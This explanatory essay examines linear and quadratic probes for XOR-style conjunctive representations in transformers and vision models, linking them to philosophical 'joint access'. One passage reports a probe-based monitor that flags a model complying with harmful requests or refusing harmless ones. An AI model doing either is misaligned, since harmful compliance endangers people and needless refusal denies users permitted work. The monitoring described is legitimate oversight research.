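# Probing Internal Activations for Conjunctive Representations as a Test of Joint Access

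## What joint access is and what a probe reads

Probing for conjunctive representations tests whether a neural network can use two pieces of information together. An experimenter records the numbers the network computes while processing an input, then trains a simple classifier to predict, from those numbers alone, something that depends on both pieces. If the classifier succeeds, the experimenter infers that those numbers encode some combination of the two. The more familiar behavioural test is to ask the network a question whose answer depends on both pieces and check whether it answers correctly.

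Here, a *content* is a piece of information that a system can represent, such as "there is a red thing" or "the statement begins with Alice". A system has *joint access* to two contents when their conjunction is available to it for report, reasoning and the control of behaviour. The idea comes from the philosophy of consciousness, where it was first applied to human beings, but it is also useful for studying artificial systems. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes the problem of deciding which processes in a language model belong to the same mind. Knowing which contents the model can access jointly would presumably help with that problem.

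### Access unity

The definition comes from *What is the Unity of Consciousness?* (Bayne and Chalmers, 2003), which starts from a distinction drawn by the philosopher Ned Block. A mental state is *access-conscious* when its content is available for verbal report, rational inference and deliberate control of behaviour. Someone who sees a red book can say that it is there, infer that they left it there yesterday, and pick it up. Two such states, with contents P and Q, are *access-unified* if the conjunction P∧Q ("P and Q") is available in the same way. Bayne and Chalmers's example is a person who sees a book while feeling a pain. That person can report both together and can also look in the book for a remedy, which requires access to both contents at once, not just to each on separate occasions.

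Joint access requires only that the conjunction be available, not that anyone be using it at the time. A person can be aware of the hum of the fridge and the colour of a neighbour's coat at once and never put the two together, though they could if they had a reason to. Joint access is therefore a claim about what a system could do, and any one thing it does is only indirect evidence for or against that claim.

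In *On a confusion about there being two types of consciousness*, Mudrik, Faivre and colleagues (2025) use "access" to mean that information in some subsystems is available to other subsystems, which have their own effects on behaviour. They note that the word can also suggest a little observer inside the head, but they do not mean this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Unity of Consciousness* (2001) similarly defines states as access-unified when their contents are accessible to the same consuming systems. A *consumer* is a later part of a system that reads a representation and acts on it.

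Patients with a "split brain", in whom surgeons have cut the main bundle of fibres between the hemispheres, show how joint access can fail on this definition. If an experimenter flashes TAXABLE with TAX in the left half of the visual field and ABLE in the right, the patient will say "ABLE", because the left hemisphere typically controls speech, but will typically write "TAX" with the left hand. Each content guides some behaviour, but no single consumer seems to get both.

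The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also lists a stronger condition, representational unity, in which the system has already integrated the two contents. It has their conjunction as directly as it has either one, so it doesn't need to retrieve P and Q separately and then infer that both hold. The difference matters for probing because a consumer that receives both contents might combine them only when a question calls for it. An experimenter who looked inside before then would find two separate codes.

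Joint access also differs from *phenomenal unity*, which is a matter of experience. Two states are phenomenally unified when there is something it is like to have both at once. Bayne and Chalmers think it plausible that all of a subject's experiences at a time are unified in this sense, but they regard the matching thesis about access as plainly false. On their view, two contents could belong to one experience even though the subject cannot use them together. Probing a network does not provide direct evidence about phenomenal unity. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction about its own results, which could arguably count as evidence for a form of access consciousness in language models but do not directly address phenomenal consciousness. Mudrik and colleagues object to treating access and experience as two types of consciousness and prefer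 to call them two necessary conditions for it. This dispute does not affect the definition of joint access, which mentions only availability.

### Each row, but not the whole card

Bayne and Chalmers argue that a system could have access to P and access to Q without access to both together, because it may have a bottleneck. If the system can report P and Q only through a channel with limited capacity, and each nearly fills that channel, then it can report either one alone but not both at once.

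Their evidence is an experiment by the psychologist George Sperling. According to Bayne and Chalmers, subjects saw a matrix of letters, three rows of four, for a fraction of a second. After it vanished, a tone indicated which row to report. Subjects got an average of 3.3 of the four letters right, whichever row was indicated, and 4.5 of the twelve when they had to report the entire matrix. They did not know in advance which row they would have to report, so it seems that each row was available just before the tone sounded, even though the three rows were not available together.

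The figures in the original differ slightly. In *The Information Available in Brief Visual Presentations*, Sperling (1960) flashed his cards for 50 milliseconds in most conditions, and his twelve-symbol cards mixed letters with digits. His five trained observers averaged 4.3 symbols when they reported the whole card. When the tone came just after the flash, they reported 76% of the cued row, or about three symbols of four, which implies that about nine of the twelve were available. The figure of 3.3 fits a condition in which the tone came slightly before the flash and accuracy was 82%. These differences don't affect the argument. Delaying the tone by one second cut accuracy to 38%, close to the whole-report level, so whatever held the extra symbols had faded by then.

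Sperling's simpler cards, with two rows of four letters, match P and Q more closely. Observers who had to report just one row, named by the tone after the flash, got 90% of its letters. If both rows were available together to the same degree, we would expect a full report to include about seven of the eight letters, but observers reported 4.4.

Bayne and Chalmers allow that the subject might have some internal access to the whole matrix that the process of reporting destroys. They find their own reading more natural, since the whole matrix does not seem to be available for reasoning or control either, but they do not claim that the experiment rules out the alternative.

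Sperling's last experiment provides more behavioural evidence on the matter. Observers had to write down the cued row first and then the other row. Their accuracy on the *first* row fell from 90% to 69%, although they had not yet written any of the second, so physically writing the second row cannot have caused the drop. Timing also suggests that writing was not the cause, because the surplus letters had mostly gone half a second to a second after the flash, and observers usually began to write after that. If reporting destroys access to the whole, it must do so early, while the person is still picking out letters from a fading image to prepare the report.

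But a defender of the rival reading can accept all of this. On their account, the whole card was accessible for an instant, but only four or five letters survived the attempt to report it, whereas on the bottleneck account the whole card was never accessible. Both accounts predict the same written answers. Replacing the verbal report with another task does not help much, because any task has to end in a response, and the same doubt applies to whatever process prepares that response.

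Phillips (2011) offers another reading in *Perception and Iconic Memory*. He questions an assumption that most philosophers make when they add up the rows, that the subject would have had the same experience of the card whichever tone followed. Other experiments show that a later stimulus can change how people perceive an earlier one at delays of around 300 milliseconds, and that a sound can change how they perceive something they saw earlier. So the tone may help determine which letters the subject consciously sees. Phillips is disputing what the subject experiences, not whether the visual system briefly stores information about nearly all the letters.

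In *Iconic versus working memory metacognition to evaluate the richness of perception*, Comay, Solovey and Barttfeld (2025) showed 101 participants a ring of letters, then asked them for the position of one letter either a quarter of a second or eight seconds after the ring disappeared. The researchers varied the number of letters to keep accuracy at about half in both conditions. Participants could handle more letters at the short delay, as Sperling would have predicted, but their confidence was a poorer guide to whether they were right. Comay and colleagues conclude that the short-lived store may be less consciously accessible than ordinary working memory. If that is correct, availability comes in degrees, and a yes-or-no test will miss some of the variation.

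All of these experimenters had to infer what was happening inside their subjects from their behavior. Someone who studies an artificial network can also save every intermediate activation, including those computed before any report begins. Researchers disagree about whether activations are more direct evidence of joint access than reports are, but they are at least a different source of evidence, and they can be read without going through the process that the rival interpretation holds responsible for the results.

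### Activations and probes

The networks studied are mostly *transformers*, the design behind today's large language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token by a vector, a list of often thousands of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each of which computes something from them and adds the result back in. The vector at each token position is therefore a running total of the layers' contributions so far, called the *residual stream*. *Activations* are the numbers a network computes while processing an input. In a transformer, researchers usually record the residual stream vectors, one per token position per layer. Activations change with every input, unlike the network's weights, which stay fixed after training.

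The entries of such a vector are not labelled, so to find out whether it carries a given content, an experimenter can train a *linear probe*, a classifier that multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the products and outputs "yes" if the total passes a threshold. To test for the content "there is a red thing", the experimenter runs the model on many sentences, some with a red thing in them and some without, and saves the vector from one layer at the last token. The experimenter then uses a fitting procedure to search for weights that give high totals for the "red" sentences and low totals for the rest, and tests those weights on sentences not used in the fitting.

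An invented layer with only two activations shows the arithmetic. The probe here takes the second activation and subtracts half of the first:

| Sentence | First activation | Second activation | Probe's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob has a blue cup | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Alice has a blue cup | 3 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Bob has a red cup | 1 | 4 | 3.5 |
| Alice has a red cup | 3 | 5 | 3.5 |

With a threshold of 2, the probe classifies every sentence correctly. The second activation rises when the cup is red, but it also rises a little when the owner is Alice. Subtracting half of the first activation cancels that smaller rise exactly. A real probe combines activations in the same way, using thousands of weights.

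The experimenter built the probe, a classifier that the model itself does not use. When the probe succeeds, the activations contain the information in a form that a weighted sum can extract. The probe's score does not show whether any later part of the model extracts that information.

### Mixing, conjunctive representation, joint access

The invented layer supports the claim that *a layer mixes two inputs*, since its second activation depends on both the owner and the colour. This is unsurprising, because a layer typically computes each of its outputs from many numbers at once. The mixing here is plain addition. Alice adds 2 to the first activation and 1 to the second whatever the colour of the cup, and red adds 3 to the second whoever owns the cup. A representation in which each content makes its own fixed contribution is *additive*.

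A stronger claim is that *the network holds a conjunctive representation*. For example, a third activation in the layer might be 0 for the first three sentences and 2 for "Alice has a red cup". Changing Bob to Alice while the cup is blue leaves this activation at 0, and so does changing blue to red while the owner is Bob. Adding those two effects predicts 0 for the last sentence, and the remaining 2 is the *interaction term*. If this term appears reliably across many sentences that differ in other ways, the code for the colour depends on the owner, which makes the representation conjunctive. Interaction terms occur in real models too. Linear probes can read from LLaMA-2-13B, Meta's language model, whether exactly one of two unrelated things is true (their "exclusive or", or XOR). Still, an interaction term might be *incidental mixing*, a by-product of some other computation that plays no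 part in using the conjunction.

The strongest claim is that *the system has joint access*. For the third activation to support this claim, a consumer would have to be able to read the 2 and use it in an answer, an inference or a choice of action. If every later layer gave that activation a weight of zero, a probe would still find the conjunction there with perfect accuracy, but the model could not use it.

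Joint access also depends on which consumer uses the conjunction. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares the contents of language models with the part of human brain activity that people can describe, control and use in deliberate reasoning. *J-Space*, an article about that research, describes a model that seems to have at least two routes for using the same fact about Spanish. One supports automatic language processing, and the other makes the fact available for explicit report and flexible reasoning. An intervention disrupted only the second. Similarly, a model might use P∧Q to get the grammar of its next word right but be unable to report the conjunction or reason from it.

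## Setting up the test: two contents and a label that separate codes cannot supply

To test for a conjunctive representation, an experimenter picks two contents, each either true or false, and writes inputs for every combination of truth values. Let *a* be "the owner is Alice" (rather than Bob) and *b* be "the cup is red" (rather than blue). Writing 1 for true and 0 for false, with the value of *a* first, gives four cells: 00 (Bob's blue cup), 10 (Alice's blue cup), 01 (Bob's red cup) and 11 (Alice's red cup). The experimenter writes the same number of sentences for each cell so that owner and colour are uncorrelated.

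The remaining choice is the label the probe must predict. There are only three ways to divide four cells into equal halves: by owner, by colour, or by whether exactly one of the two contents is true, which is their XOR. Someone who knows only the owner, or only the colour, can guess the XOR no better than chance. Many tasks have this structure. For example, *Inter-synaptic learning of combination rules in a cortical network model* describes rules in which the correct response to a stimulus depends on the context, so neither the stimulus nor the context predicts the response alone.

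### Why the label cannot be AND

A linear probe can read AND (yes for Alice's red cup, no for everything else) from a layer that keeps the two contents entirely separate. Decoding AND therefore doesn't establish joint access, even though joint access concerns the conjunction P∧Q.

In an additive representation, the vector of activations *h* has the form

h = c + a·u + b·v

where *c* is the vector for Bob's blue cup, *u* is what Alice adds and *v* is what red adds. The invented two-activation layer in the previous section had this form, with c = (1, 1), u = (2, 1) and v = (0, 3). A probe that simply adds the two activations gives these totals:

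| Sentence | Activations | Total | AND | OR | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob has a blue cup | 1, 1 | 2 | no | no | no |
| Alice has a blue cup | 3, 2 | 5 | no | yes | yes |
| Bob has a red cup | 1, 4 | 5 | no | yes | yes |
| Alice has a red cup | 3, 5 | 8 | yes | yes | no |

A threshold of 6.5 gets AND right in every row, and a threshold of 3.5 does the same for OR, although nothing in the layer depends on the combination of the two contents. The same is true of any additive layer from which linear probes can read both contents cleanly. Some weighted sum of the activations rises with each content, so a high enough threshold picks out the cell where both are true. Success at AND or OR is therefore not evidence of a conjunctive representation.

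No single threshold works for XOR, because it would have to separate the two 5s from both the 2 and the 8. There are sixteen ways to label four cells yes or no, and a linear probe can get all of them from an additive code except XOR and its opposite. The course notes *The XOR Problem* describe XOR as the simplest Boolean function that a single-layer perceptron cannot compute. This early kind of neural network makes its decisions in the same way as a linear probe.

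### The 75% ceiling

Other weights do not help. Let *w* be any set of weights and *s* the total it gives for a cell. In an additive representation,

- s00 = w·c
- s10 = w·c + w·u
- s01 = w·c + w·v
- s11 = w·c + w·u + w·v

The sums s00 + s11 and s10 + s01 both equal 2w·c + w·u + w·v, whatever the weights. To get XOR right, the probe would need s10 and s01 to be above the threshold T, and s00 and s11 to be at or below it. Then s10 + s01 would exceed 2T and s00 + s11 would not, which is impossible because the sums are equal. The probe must therefore get at least one cell wrong. It can get the other three right, as the OR probe does in the table, so its maximum accuracy is 75% when the cells are equal in size.

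*Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* depicts an additive code for shape and colour as a square with one stimulus at each corner. To read XOR, a probe would have to separate one pair of opposite corners from the other with a flat cut, which is impossible because the diagonals cross.

Real sentences also differ in ways other than owner and colour. The experimenter can control for this by writing every sentence in four versions that differ only in owner and colour. If the rest of the sentence adds its own fixed vector, that vector shifts all four totals equally, so the probe still gets at most three of every four right. Random noise doesn't raise this limit on expected accuracy either, provided it has the same distribution in all four versions.

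A trained probe will often do much worse than 75% on an additive layer. A linear model that minimises squared error on XOR ends up with weights of zero and outputs one half for every input (*deep feedforward networks*, a set of textbook notes). This happens because the average activations are identical for the "yes" and "no" sentences (both equal c + u/2 + v/2), so the activations are uncorrelated with the label. A score of 65% is therefore hard to interpret, since it might come from a weak conjunctive code or from a chance imbalance in the training sentences that pushed the probe towards OR. A score reliably above 75% rules out an additive code, if the design is sound.

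### The interaction term

What lifts a probe above the ceiling is the interaction term:

I = h11 − h10 − h01 + h00

In an additive layer, the terms cancel and I is zero. In any other layer, the average activations for the four cells have the form h = c + a·u + b·v + ab·I, where the last term is nonzero only when both contents are true.

The previous section also included a hypothetical third activation that is 2 for "Alice has a red cup" and 0 for the other sentences, which makes I equal to (0, 0, 2). A probe can add the first two activations and subtract three times the third. The totals become 2, 5, 5 and 2, so a threshold of 3.5 separates the XOR classes perfectly. More generally, a probe can read XOR if its weights make each content alone raise the total by the same amount and the interaction lower it by twice that amount. Such weights exist whenever I points outside the plane that contains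 *u* and *v*, which is easily possible in a layer with thousands of activations.

Noise limits how useful this is. Suppose each activation also varies randomly and independently, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The probe just described gets about 99% of sentences right. If the third activation were 0.2 instead of 2 for Alice's red cup, the probe would have to subtract thirty times its value to get the same totals. That would also multiply its noise by thirty, and accuracy would fall to about 60%. An OR probe that ignored the third activation would do better, at close to 75%. So XOR is readable only when the interaction term is large relative to the noise, and a probe can miss a small but real interaction.

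Neuroscientists estimate the same quantity one neuron at a time. In *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues (2026) showed two macaques one of two colours followed by one of two shapes, and modelled each neuron's firing rate as the sum of a colour effect, a shape effect and an interaction between them. Rentzeperis, Nikolaev and colleagues (2014) explain the usual terms in *Distributed processing of color and form in the visual cortex*. A "pure" neuron responds to one feature, a "linearly mixed" neuron adds up its responses to several, and a "nonlinearly mixed" neuron responds in a way that no such sum can reproduce. In their example, the responses of pure and linearly mixed neurons to three stimuli lie on a line, so a linear decoder cannot separate the middle one from the other two. Replacing one of those neurons with a nonlinearly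 mixed one spreads the responses over a plane, which lets the decoder separate any one from the rest.

### One unit is enough

A network needs very little machinery to produce an interaction term. Many networks use *ReLU* units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Consider a single unit that computes max(0, a + b − 1). Its output is 1 when both contents are true and 0 in the other three cells. A linear probe with access to *a*, *b* and this unit can compute

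a + b − 2·max(0, a + b − 1)

which equals 0, 1, 1 and 0 for the cells 00, 10, 01 and 11. That is XOR.

Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1985) gave an early version of this construction in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*. Their network has one hidden unit with a threshold of 1.5, so it turns on only when both inputs are on. The output unit adds the two inputs, subtracts twice the hidden unit's value and turns on if the result exceeds 0.5. They point out that the hidden unit is just another input to the output unit. In a probing experiment, the probe takes the place of the output unit.

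The hidden unit in these examples computes AND. A unit that computed OR would work equally well, since 2·OR − a − b is also XOR. A linear probe can therefore read XOR from a layer even if the network has not computed it. The layer may simply have a separate code for P∧Q, the conjunction in the definition of joint access. XOR is a useful label because it can reveal such a code, while the AND label gives the same result with or without one.

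*Compressed Computation* (Newgas, 2025) reports a similar result in a small network, a single layer of ReLU units trained so that a linear readout could recover the AND of every pair among 100 inputs, only a few of which were on at once. Every unit responded to every input, with one of two weights in no discernible pattern, and the readout combined many units to recover each AND, so no pair had its own unit. Newgas shows that a different weighted sum of the same units gives XOR, or any other truth table for the pair, with some error. Noise in the units affects XOR more than it affects the readout of a single input, because XOR needs larger weights. In his worked example, the largest weight is about 13 for XOR and 4 for a single input.

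A negative result in one layer, such as a probe stuck at 75% accuracy, doesn't show that the system lacks joint access, because the next layer could form the conjunction with a single ReLU unit.

All of this assumes that the probe is linear. XOR equals a + b − 2ab, so a probe that can multiply activations can compute the interaction on its own. *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* similarly notes that, in brains, a nonlinear decoder can get the XOR of two cues from cells that each carry only one, while a linear decoder cannot.

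### Which two contents to cross

Some pairs of contents have an XOR that means something in its own right. Take truth and negation, with these four statements:

| Statement | True? | Contains "not"? | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | yes | no | yes |
| Paris is not in France | no | yes | yes |
| Paris is in Peru | no | no | no |
| Paris is not in Peru | yes | yes | no |

The XOR column records whether the city is in the named country. A language model plausibly retrieves that fact before it processes "not", and may store it as a single content. If so, a probe could read the XOR of truth and negation even if the model never combined the two.

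The problem arises whenever a layer has separate, additive codes for the location fact *x* and for negation *b*, so that h = c + x·p + b·q. If *a* is the truth of the statement, then x = a + b − 2ab, and substituting this gives a truth-by-negation interaction with coefficient −2p. The same layer is therefore additive in location and negation but conjunctive in truth and negation. Any two of the three labels determine the third, so the two-by-two design cannot show which two are basic. The experimenter has to argue for that choice on other grounds.

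The alternative is an arbitrary pair of contents, such as who makes a statement and whether it contains "not", which the best-known experiments on LLaMA-2-13B included. It is hard to think of a single fact that is true exactly when Alice speaks without a "not" or Bob speaks with one, so success is harder to explain as retrieval of one stored content. But it is also hard to think of a reason for the model to use that combination, which makes incidental mixing a more likely explanation. Arbitrary contents still seem the better starting point for a study of joint access, because other experiments can test whether the mixing is incidental, whereas more probing cannot fix a label that stands for one content.

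### Swapping features between objects

Some conjunctions specify which features belong together. A scene with a red square and a blue circle has the same colours and shapes as a scene with a red circle and a blue square. To tell the scenes apart, a system needs binding information, which the swap design tests for by using a probe to classify the scenes. A text version would compare "Alice has a red cup and Bob has a blue cup" with "Alice has a blue cup and Bob has a red cup". Brain-imaging researchers also use this design.

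*Formalizing the Binding Problem* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two codes for a scene. The *feature code* lists which features are present, and the *object code* lists which objects are present, where an object is a particular combination of features. The object code determines the feature code, but not the reverse. The swapped scenes are a minimal example because they have different object codes but the same feature code. The paper measures binding beyond features as the mutual information I(O; Z | F), which is the information that the representation Z gives about the object code O to someone who already knows the feature code F. If both swapped scenes are equally common, this is at most one bit.

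The swap design differs from a test that crosses two facts about the whole scene, such as "there is a red thing" and "there is a circle". In that test both facts vary, and separate codes for them contain enough information to work out their XOR, although a linear probe can't extract it. In the swap design neither fact varies, so separate codes for them are the same in both scenes, and even a probe that can multiply can do no better than chance. The score to beat is therefore 50%, rather than the 75% for the crossed test.

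If the red object is always on the left, a probe can classify the scenes from the shape on the left alone, without any code for which colour goes with which shape. The experimenter should therefore put the red object on each side equally often. The label "the red thing is a square" is then true when the left object is both red and square and when it is neither, which makes it the opposite of XOR for the left object's colour and shape. If the layer codes these two contents additively, the probe can again score at most 75%. A score between 50% and 75% could then reflect separate codes for what is at each location, and only a score above 75% would be evidence of a conjunctive representation.

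Larger displays extend the same idea. Huang and colleagues made images from eight colours and eight shapes, which allow 64 kinds of object. For each image they chose six colours and six shapes, then picked 18 of the 36 possible combinations so that every chosen colour and shape appeared. Judging by the entropies they report, about eight billion scenes share each set of colours and shapes. *Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models* (2026) instead places one small target among 10 to 50 distractors, and the probe must identify the target's colour and shape together from six possible answers. If the target were alone, separate codes for colour and shape would be enough, since each answer is an AND of the two. Distractors that share the target's features make the task a test of binding, and each image also contains several lures meant to mislead the probe.

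### Faults that let a probe succeed without a conjunction

Unequal cell sizes raise the ceiling on XOR accuracy for an additive layer, which is 100% minus the share of the smallest cell. If 10 of 100 sentences are about Alice's red cup and each of the other cells has 30, an OR probe gets only those 10 wrong and scores 90%. Huang and colleagues check for a similar problem in their images. A probe that always answers "absent" is right about 46 of the 64 possible objects, or 71.9%. A probe that knows which colours and shapes are present, and guesses that every combination of them is too, also gets 46 right, so knowing the features gives no advantage over the constant guess. They report how much each probe reduces the error of the constant guess, because even a useless probe would have high raw accuracy.

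A third variable can also track the XOR label. In the first experiment by Wójcik and colleagues, macaques received a reward after a blue square or a green diamond but not after the other two combinations, so XOR and reward were the same label. The researchers recorded 376 neurons and could still decode XOR late in training, when colour and shape had become harder to decode, but they acknowledge that some of their XOR results could reflect expectation of reward or preparation to move. Their second experiment added two new colours that followed the same rule. Before the shape appeared, when the animals could not yet know whether a reward was coming, the researchers could study how the neurons combined the rule a colour signalled with whether that colour was new. They also reanalysed older recordings from a matching task in which correct "match" and "no match" trials both earned a reward, and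 again found that training concentrated the neurons' responses on what the task required.

With a language model, the third cue might be a word. If the text uses "but" in the two cells where exactly one content is true and "and" in the other two, that word supplies the answer. Asking the model to report the XOR also creates a cue, because the activations may then contain the planned answer, "yes" or "no", which a probe can read as a single content.

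Shared material between the training and test sentences can raise or lower the score. A linear probe with thousands of weights can memorise individual sentences, so near-copies in the test set will inflate its score. A random split can also lower it. Suppose eight sentences mention a teapot, four with XOR true and four with XOR false, and six of them, including all four true ones, fall in the training set. The probe may learn to associate "teapot" with true, in which case it will get both remaining sentences wrong. Keeping all four versions of a sentence on the same side of the split removes this bias, because the words they share then appear equally often with each answer. Huang and colleagues go further, using different sets of features and objects for training and testing so that their probes cannot succeed by remembering particular scenes.

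## Choosing the probe and where in the network to read

After fixing the inputs and the label, the experimenter must choose a probe and decide which activations to give it. A stronger probe can extract more of the information in the activations, but it may also combine the two contents itself. In that case, its success shows only that the probe had access to both contents.

### Two networks that share no connection

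Suppose one network receives only the owner's name and another receives only the colour of the cup. The networks are not connected and could run on different computers. One activation in the owner network is 1 for Bob and 3 for Alice, and one activation in the colour network is 2 for blue and 5 for red. An experimenter puts the two numbers in a vector (x, y) and trains a probe on it to predict the XOR of the two contents.

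The combined vector is additive, because neither activation can depend on the other network's input. A linear probe therefore can't exceed 75%. A *quadratic probe*, which may also multiply pairs of activations, can compute (x − 2)(y − 3.5):

| Sentence | x | y | (x − 2)(y − 3.5) | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob has a blue cup | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | no |
| Alice has a blue cup | 3 | 2 | −1.5 | yes |
| Bob has a red cup | 1 | 5 | −1.5 | yes |
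| Alice has a red cup | 3 | 5 | 1.5 | no |

The product is negative exactly when the XOR is true, so this probe is 100% accurate. But the conjunction exists only in the probe. Neither network has any information about the other's input, and no part of either could use the conjunction.

In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) measured the same contrast. They encoded two binary variables additively in 64 activations and trained probes to predict whether the variables matched, which is the negation of XOR. A linear probe was 50.1% accurate and a quadratic probe was 100% accurate.

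They also ran a test with Pythia, a family of small language models, that resembles the case of two unconnected networks. They took a subject from one sentence and a verb from another, and trained probes to judge whether the two agreed in number. The model had processed each sentence separately, so it had never combined that subject with that verb. Even so, a probe that multiplied two weighted sums scored between 0.90 and 0.96, depending on the size of the model. The score is the chance that the probe ranks a random agreeing pair above a random disagreeing one, so guessing gives 0.5. A linear probe scored between 0.73 and 0.76, probably above 0.5 because singular and plural were not equally common.

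Quadratic probes can still be useful for other purposes. Lee and Kondor also built a monitor for cases where a model complies with a harmful request or refuses a harmless one, which is an XOR of risk and refusal. The quadratic version scored 0.974 and the linear version 0.906. For someone who only wants to catch such cases, it doesn't matter whether the model or the monitor combines the two features, but a test of joint access has to determine whether the model does.

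*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, distinguishes a property that a network encodes from one that is merely computable from its activations. The review recommends using simple probes, comparing them with probes trained on random representations, and scoring them on both complexity and accuracy. These are sensible precautions against a probe that memorises its training data or fits noise, but they would not necessarily catch the problem with the two networks. Those networks' activations do carry both contents, so the quadratic probe would easily beat one trained on random representations, and a single product is about as simple as a nonlinear probe gets. For joint access, whether the probe can multiply matters more than its size.

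There is no obvious compromise between the two kinds of probe. Lee and Kondor consider families of probes that have a limited number of adjustable weights and remain equally capable however one rotates, stretches or shifts the activation axes. They prove that the only such families are the polynomials up to some fixed degree. Linear probes are the degree-one family, and the degree-two family already contains every product of two activations.

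Removing the separate effects of the two contents before using a powerful probe may not solve this problem, because the removal can miss nonlinear traces of each content. *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* (2026) gives an example from models of atomic structures. The researchers removed everything in the models' activations that a linear method could predict from chemical composition, then used probes to predict average atomic mass, which depends only on composition. A linear probe explained essentially none of the variation, as it should have, but a nonlinear probe made of decision trees explained 68% to 95%, because it could rebuild the composition from the remaining nonlinear traces. A nonlinear probe for XOR could rebuild the owner and the colour in the same way, and then combine them.

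### When the network can multiply too

A quadratic probe is easier to justify when both sets of activations come from the same transformer. Transformers move information between tokens by *attention*, which compares two tokens by multiplying their vectors. The next layer could therefore compute the product of two tokens' activations.

*Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (Li, Salehi and colleagues, 2025) used a quadratic probe for this reason. A vision transformer splits an image into small patches and represents each as a token. The probe took the activations for two patches and predicted whether both belonged to the same object. On DINOv2-Large, a vision transformer trained on images without labels, the probe was 90.2% accurate at the best layer, about three-quarters of the way through the network. Always answering "different" would have been 72.6%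 accurate. A linear probe, which could only add a score for one patch to a score for the other, did much worse from the middle layers onward.

The probe's success shows that a single attention step with the right weights could extract the relation. This seems relevant because joint access depends on what information is available. But a trained network's weights are fixed, and the probe doesn't show that any part of DINOv2-Large has the weights needed. In the two unconnected networks, no later layer receives both codes, so none could extract the relation whatever its weights.

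The choice of patches to compare also matters. *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* (2026) reports that the probability of grouping two patches of the same object falls roughly exponentially with the distance between them, down to a floor above zero. A weaker part of the signal does not fade with distance and tracks the kind of object. As a result, the signal is weaker across large objects, and patches from two separate dogs are grouped more readily than patches from a dog and a chair. The 90% figure therefore partly measures whether patches are close together or look like the same kind of thing, and is less a measure of whether the model has picked out an individual object.

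### How much binding information an image model holds

Huang and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the same-object probe, set out to measure all the binding information in a representation, whether or not a linear probe can read it. Their *binding information* is the mutual information I(O; Z), the number of bits by which knowing the representation Z reduces uncertainty about the object code O (which combinations of colour and shape are present). Some of those bits concern only the feature code F (which colours and shapes are present), and subtracting them gives the measure of binding beyond features from the previous section:

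I(O; Z | F) = I(O; Z) − I(F; Z)

The subtraction is valid because the object code determines the feature code, so the information Z contains about O includes all the information it contains about F.

Huang and colleagues estimate I(O; Z) by subtracting a probe's average prediction error, measured in bits, from the uncertainty about O when Z is unknown. This error can't be smaller than the uncertainty that remains once Z is known, so a weak probe gives an underestimate. The probe works through the possible objects one at a time, and for each it also receives the correct answers for the earlier objects.

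In their test images of coloured shapes, the object code has 39.9 bits of uncertainty and the feature code 7.0, which leaves 32.9 bits for binding beyond the features. They applied several probes to DINOv2-Large. Most read only the *summary token*, an extra token that gathers information about the whole image, while the last one read the tokens for all the patches:

| Probe | Activations | I(O; Z) | I(O; Z \| F) | Share of 32.9 bits |
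|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Summary token | 5.7 bits | 0.3 bits | 0.8% |
| Quadratic | Summary token | 17.9 bits | 12.5 bits | 37.9% |
| Deep network, four layers | Summary token | 19.4 bits | 13.9 bits | 42.4% |
| Attention, then quadratic | All patch tokens | 36.8 bits | 31.0 bits | 94.1% |

A linear probe can detect a combination only if the network has already put it into a form that a weighted sum can extract. By this measure, the summary token contains almost no binding, although the figure depends on the estimate of feature information. Huang and colleagues subtract a quadratic probe's estimate, 5.4 bits, from all three results for the summary token. A linear probe found only 2.6 bits of feature information, and subtracting that instead would leave 3.1 bits of binding, or about 9%.

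The 37.9% from the quadratic probe can't be an artefact of exactly the same kind as the one in the two-network example. If the summary token only listed the colours and shapes present, I(O; Z | F) would be zero, whatever products the probe computed. The estimate could still be too high, because it counts any feature information that the feature probe missed as binding. But the features account for at most 7.0 bits. Subtracting all of them from 17.9 leaves 10.9 bits, a third of the total, so the summary token does contain information about which colours go with which shapes.

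The form of that information is less clear. The deep probe did only slightly better than the quadratic one, so Huang and colleagues infer that most of the information is quadratic. They then restricted the quadratic probe to use the same "red" weights for every red object and the same "square" weights for every square one, and its error rose by only 2.4 bits. They interpret this as a conjunctive encoding of objects. But the token might instead store where each colour is and, separately, where each shape is. The restricted probe takes a dot product of a colour reading and a shape reading, which could be large whenever the two places match. The probe itself would then be matching colours to shapes.

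Binding information measures what an ideal reader could work out from a system's activations, which may be much more than the system has put together. Suppose one of the two unconnected networks receives the image in outline, without colours, and the other receives only a patch of colour at each location. If each encodes its own input perfectly, their combined activations determine every object in the scene, so I(O; Z | F) takes its maximum value of 32.9 bits. Yet neither network could distinguish a red square from a blue one. Huang and colleagues prove that processing an image never adds binding information, so the raw pixels contain at least as much as any layer does.

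The attention probe on the patch tokens requires the least of the network. For each possible object, it scores every patch, averages the tokens in proportion to their scores, and reads the result with a quadratic probe. When the object was present, the highest score almost always went to the patch that contained it, so the probe itself does the searching. At that patch, the codes for "red" and "square" could just add, because a threshold can read AND from an additive code. The 94.1% result therefore doesn't require an interaction term anywhere in the network. It does show what a consumer could recover if it can search every position. This assumption is realistic for models that combine vision and language, because they typically pass all the patch tokens to the language part, which can search them by attention. It is unrealistic for a system that passes on only the summary token.

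The measure varies with the difficulty of the scene. When Huang and colleagues raised the camera in computer-generated scenes so that objects hid one another less, the share of binding information they could decode from DINOv2-Large rose from 45.0% to 58.7%. They acknowledge that their probes don't measure whether the model uses the information they decode, and that the model's own readout may be unable to access some of it.

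### Storing a conjunction linearly and reading it linearly

A linear probe can't multiply its inputs, so a score reliably above 75% on XOR is good evidence that the network has done some combining. A low score is evidence against this only if the probe would have found a conjunction had the network stored one.

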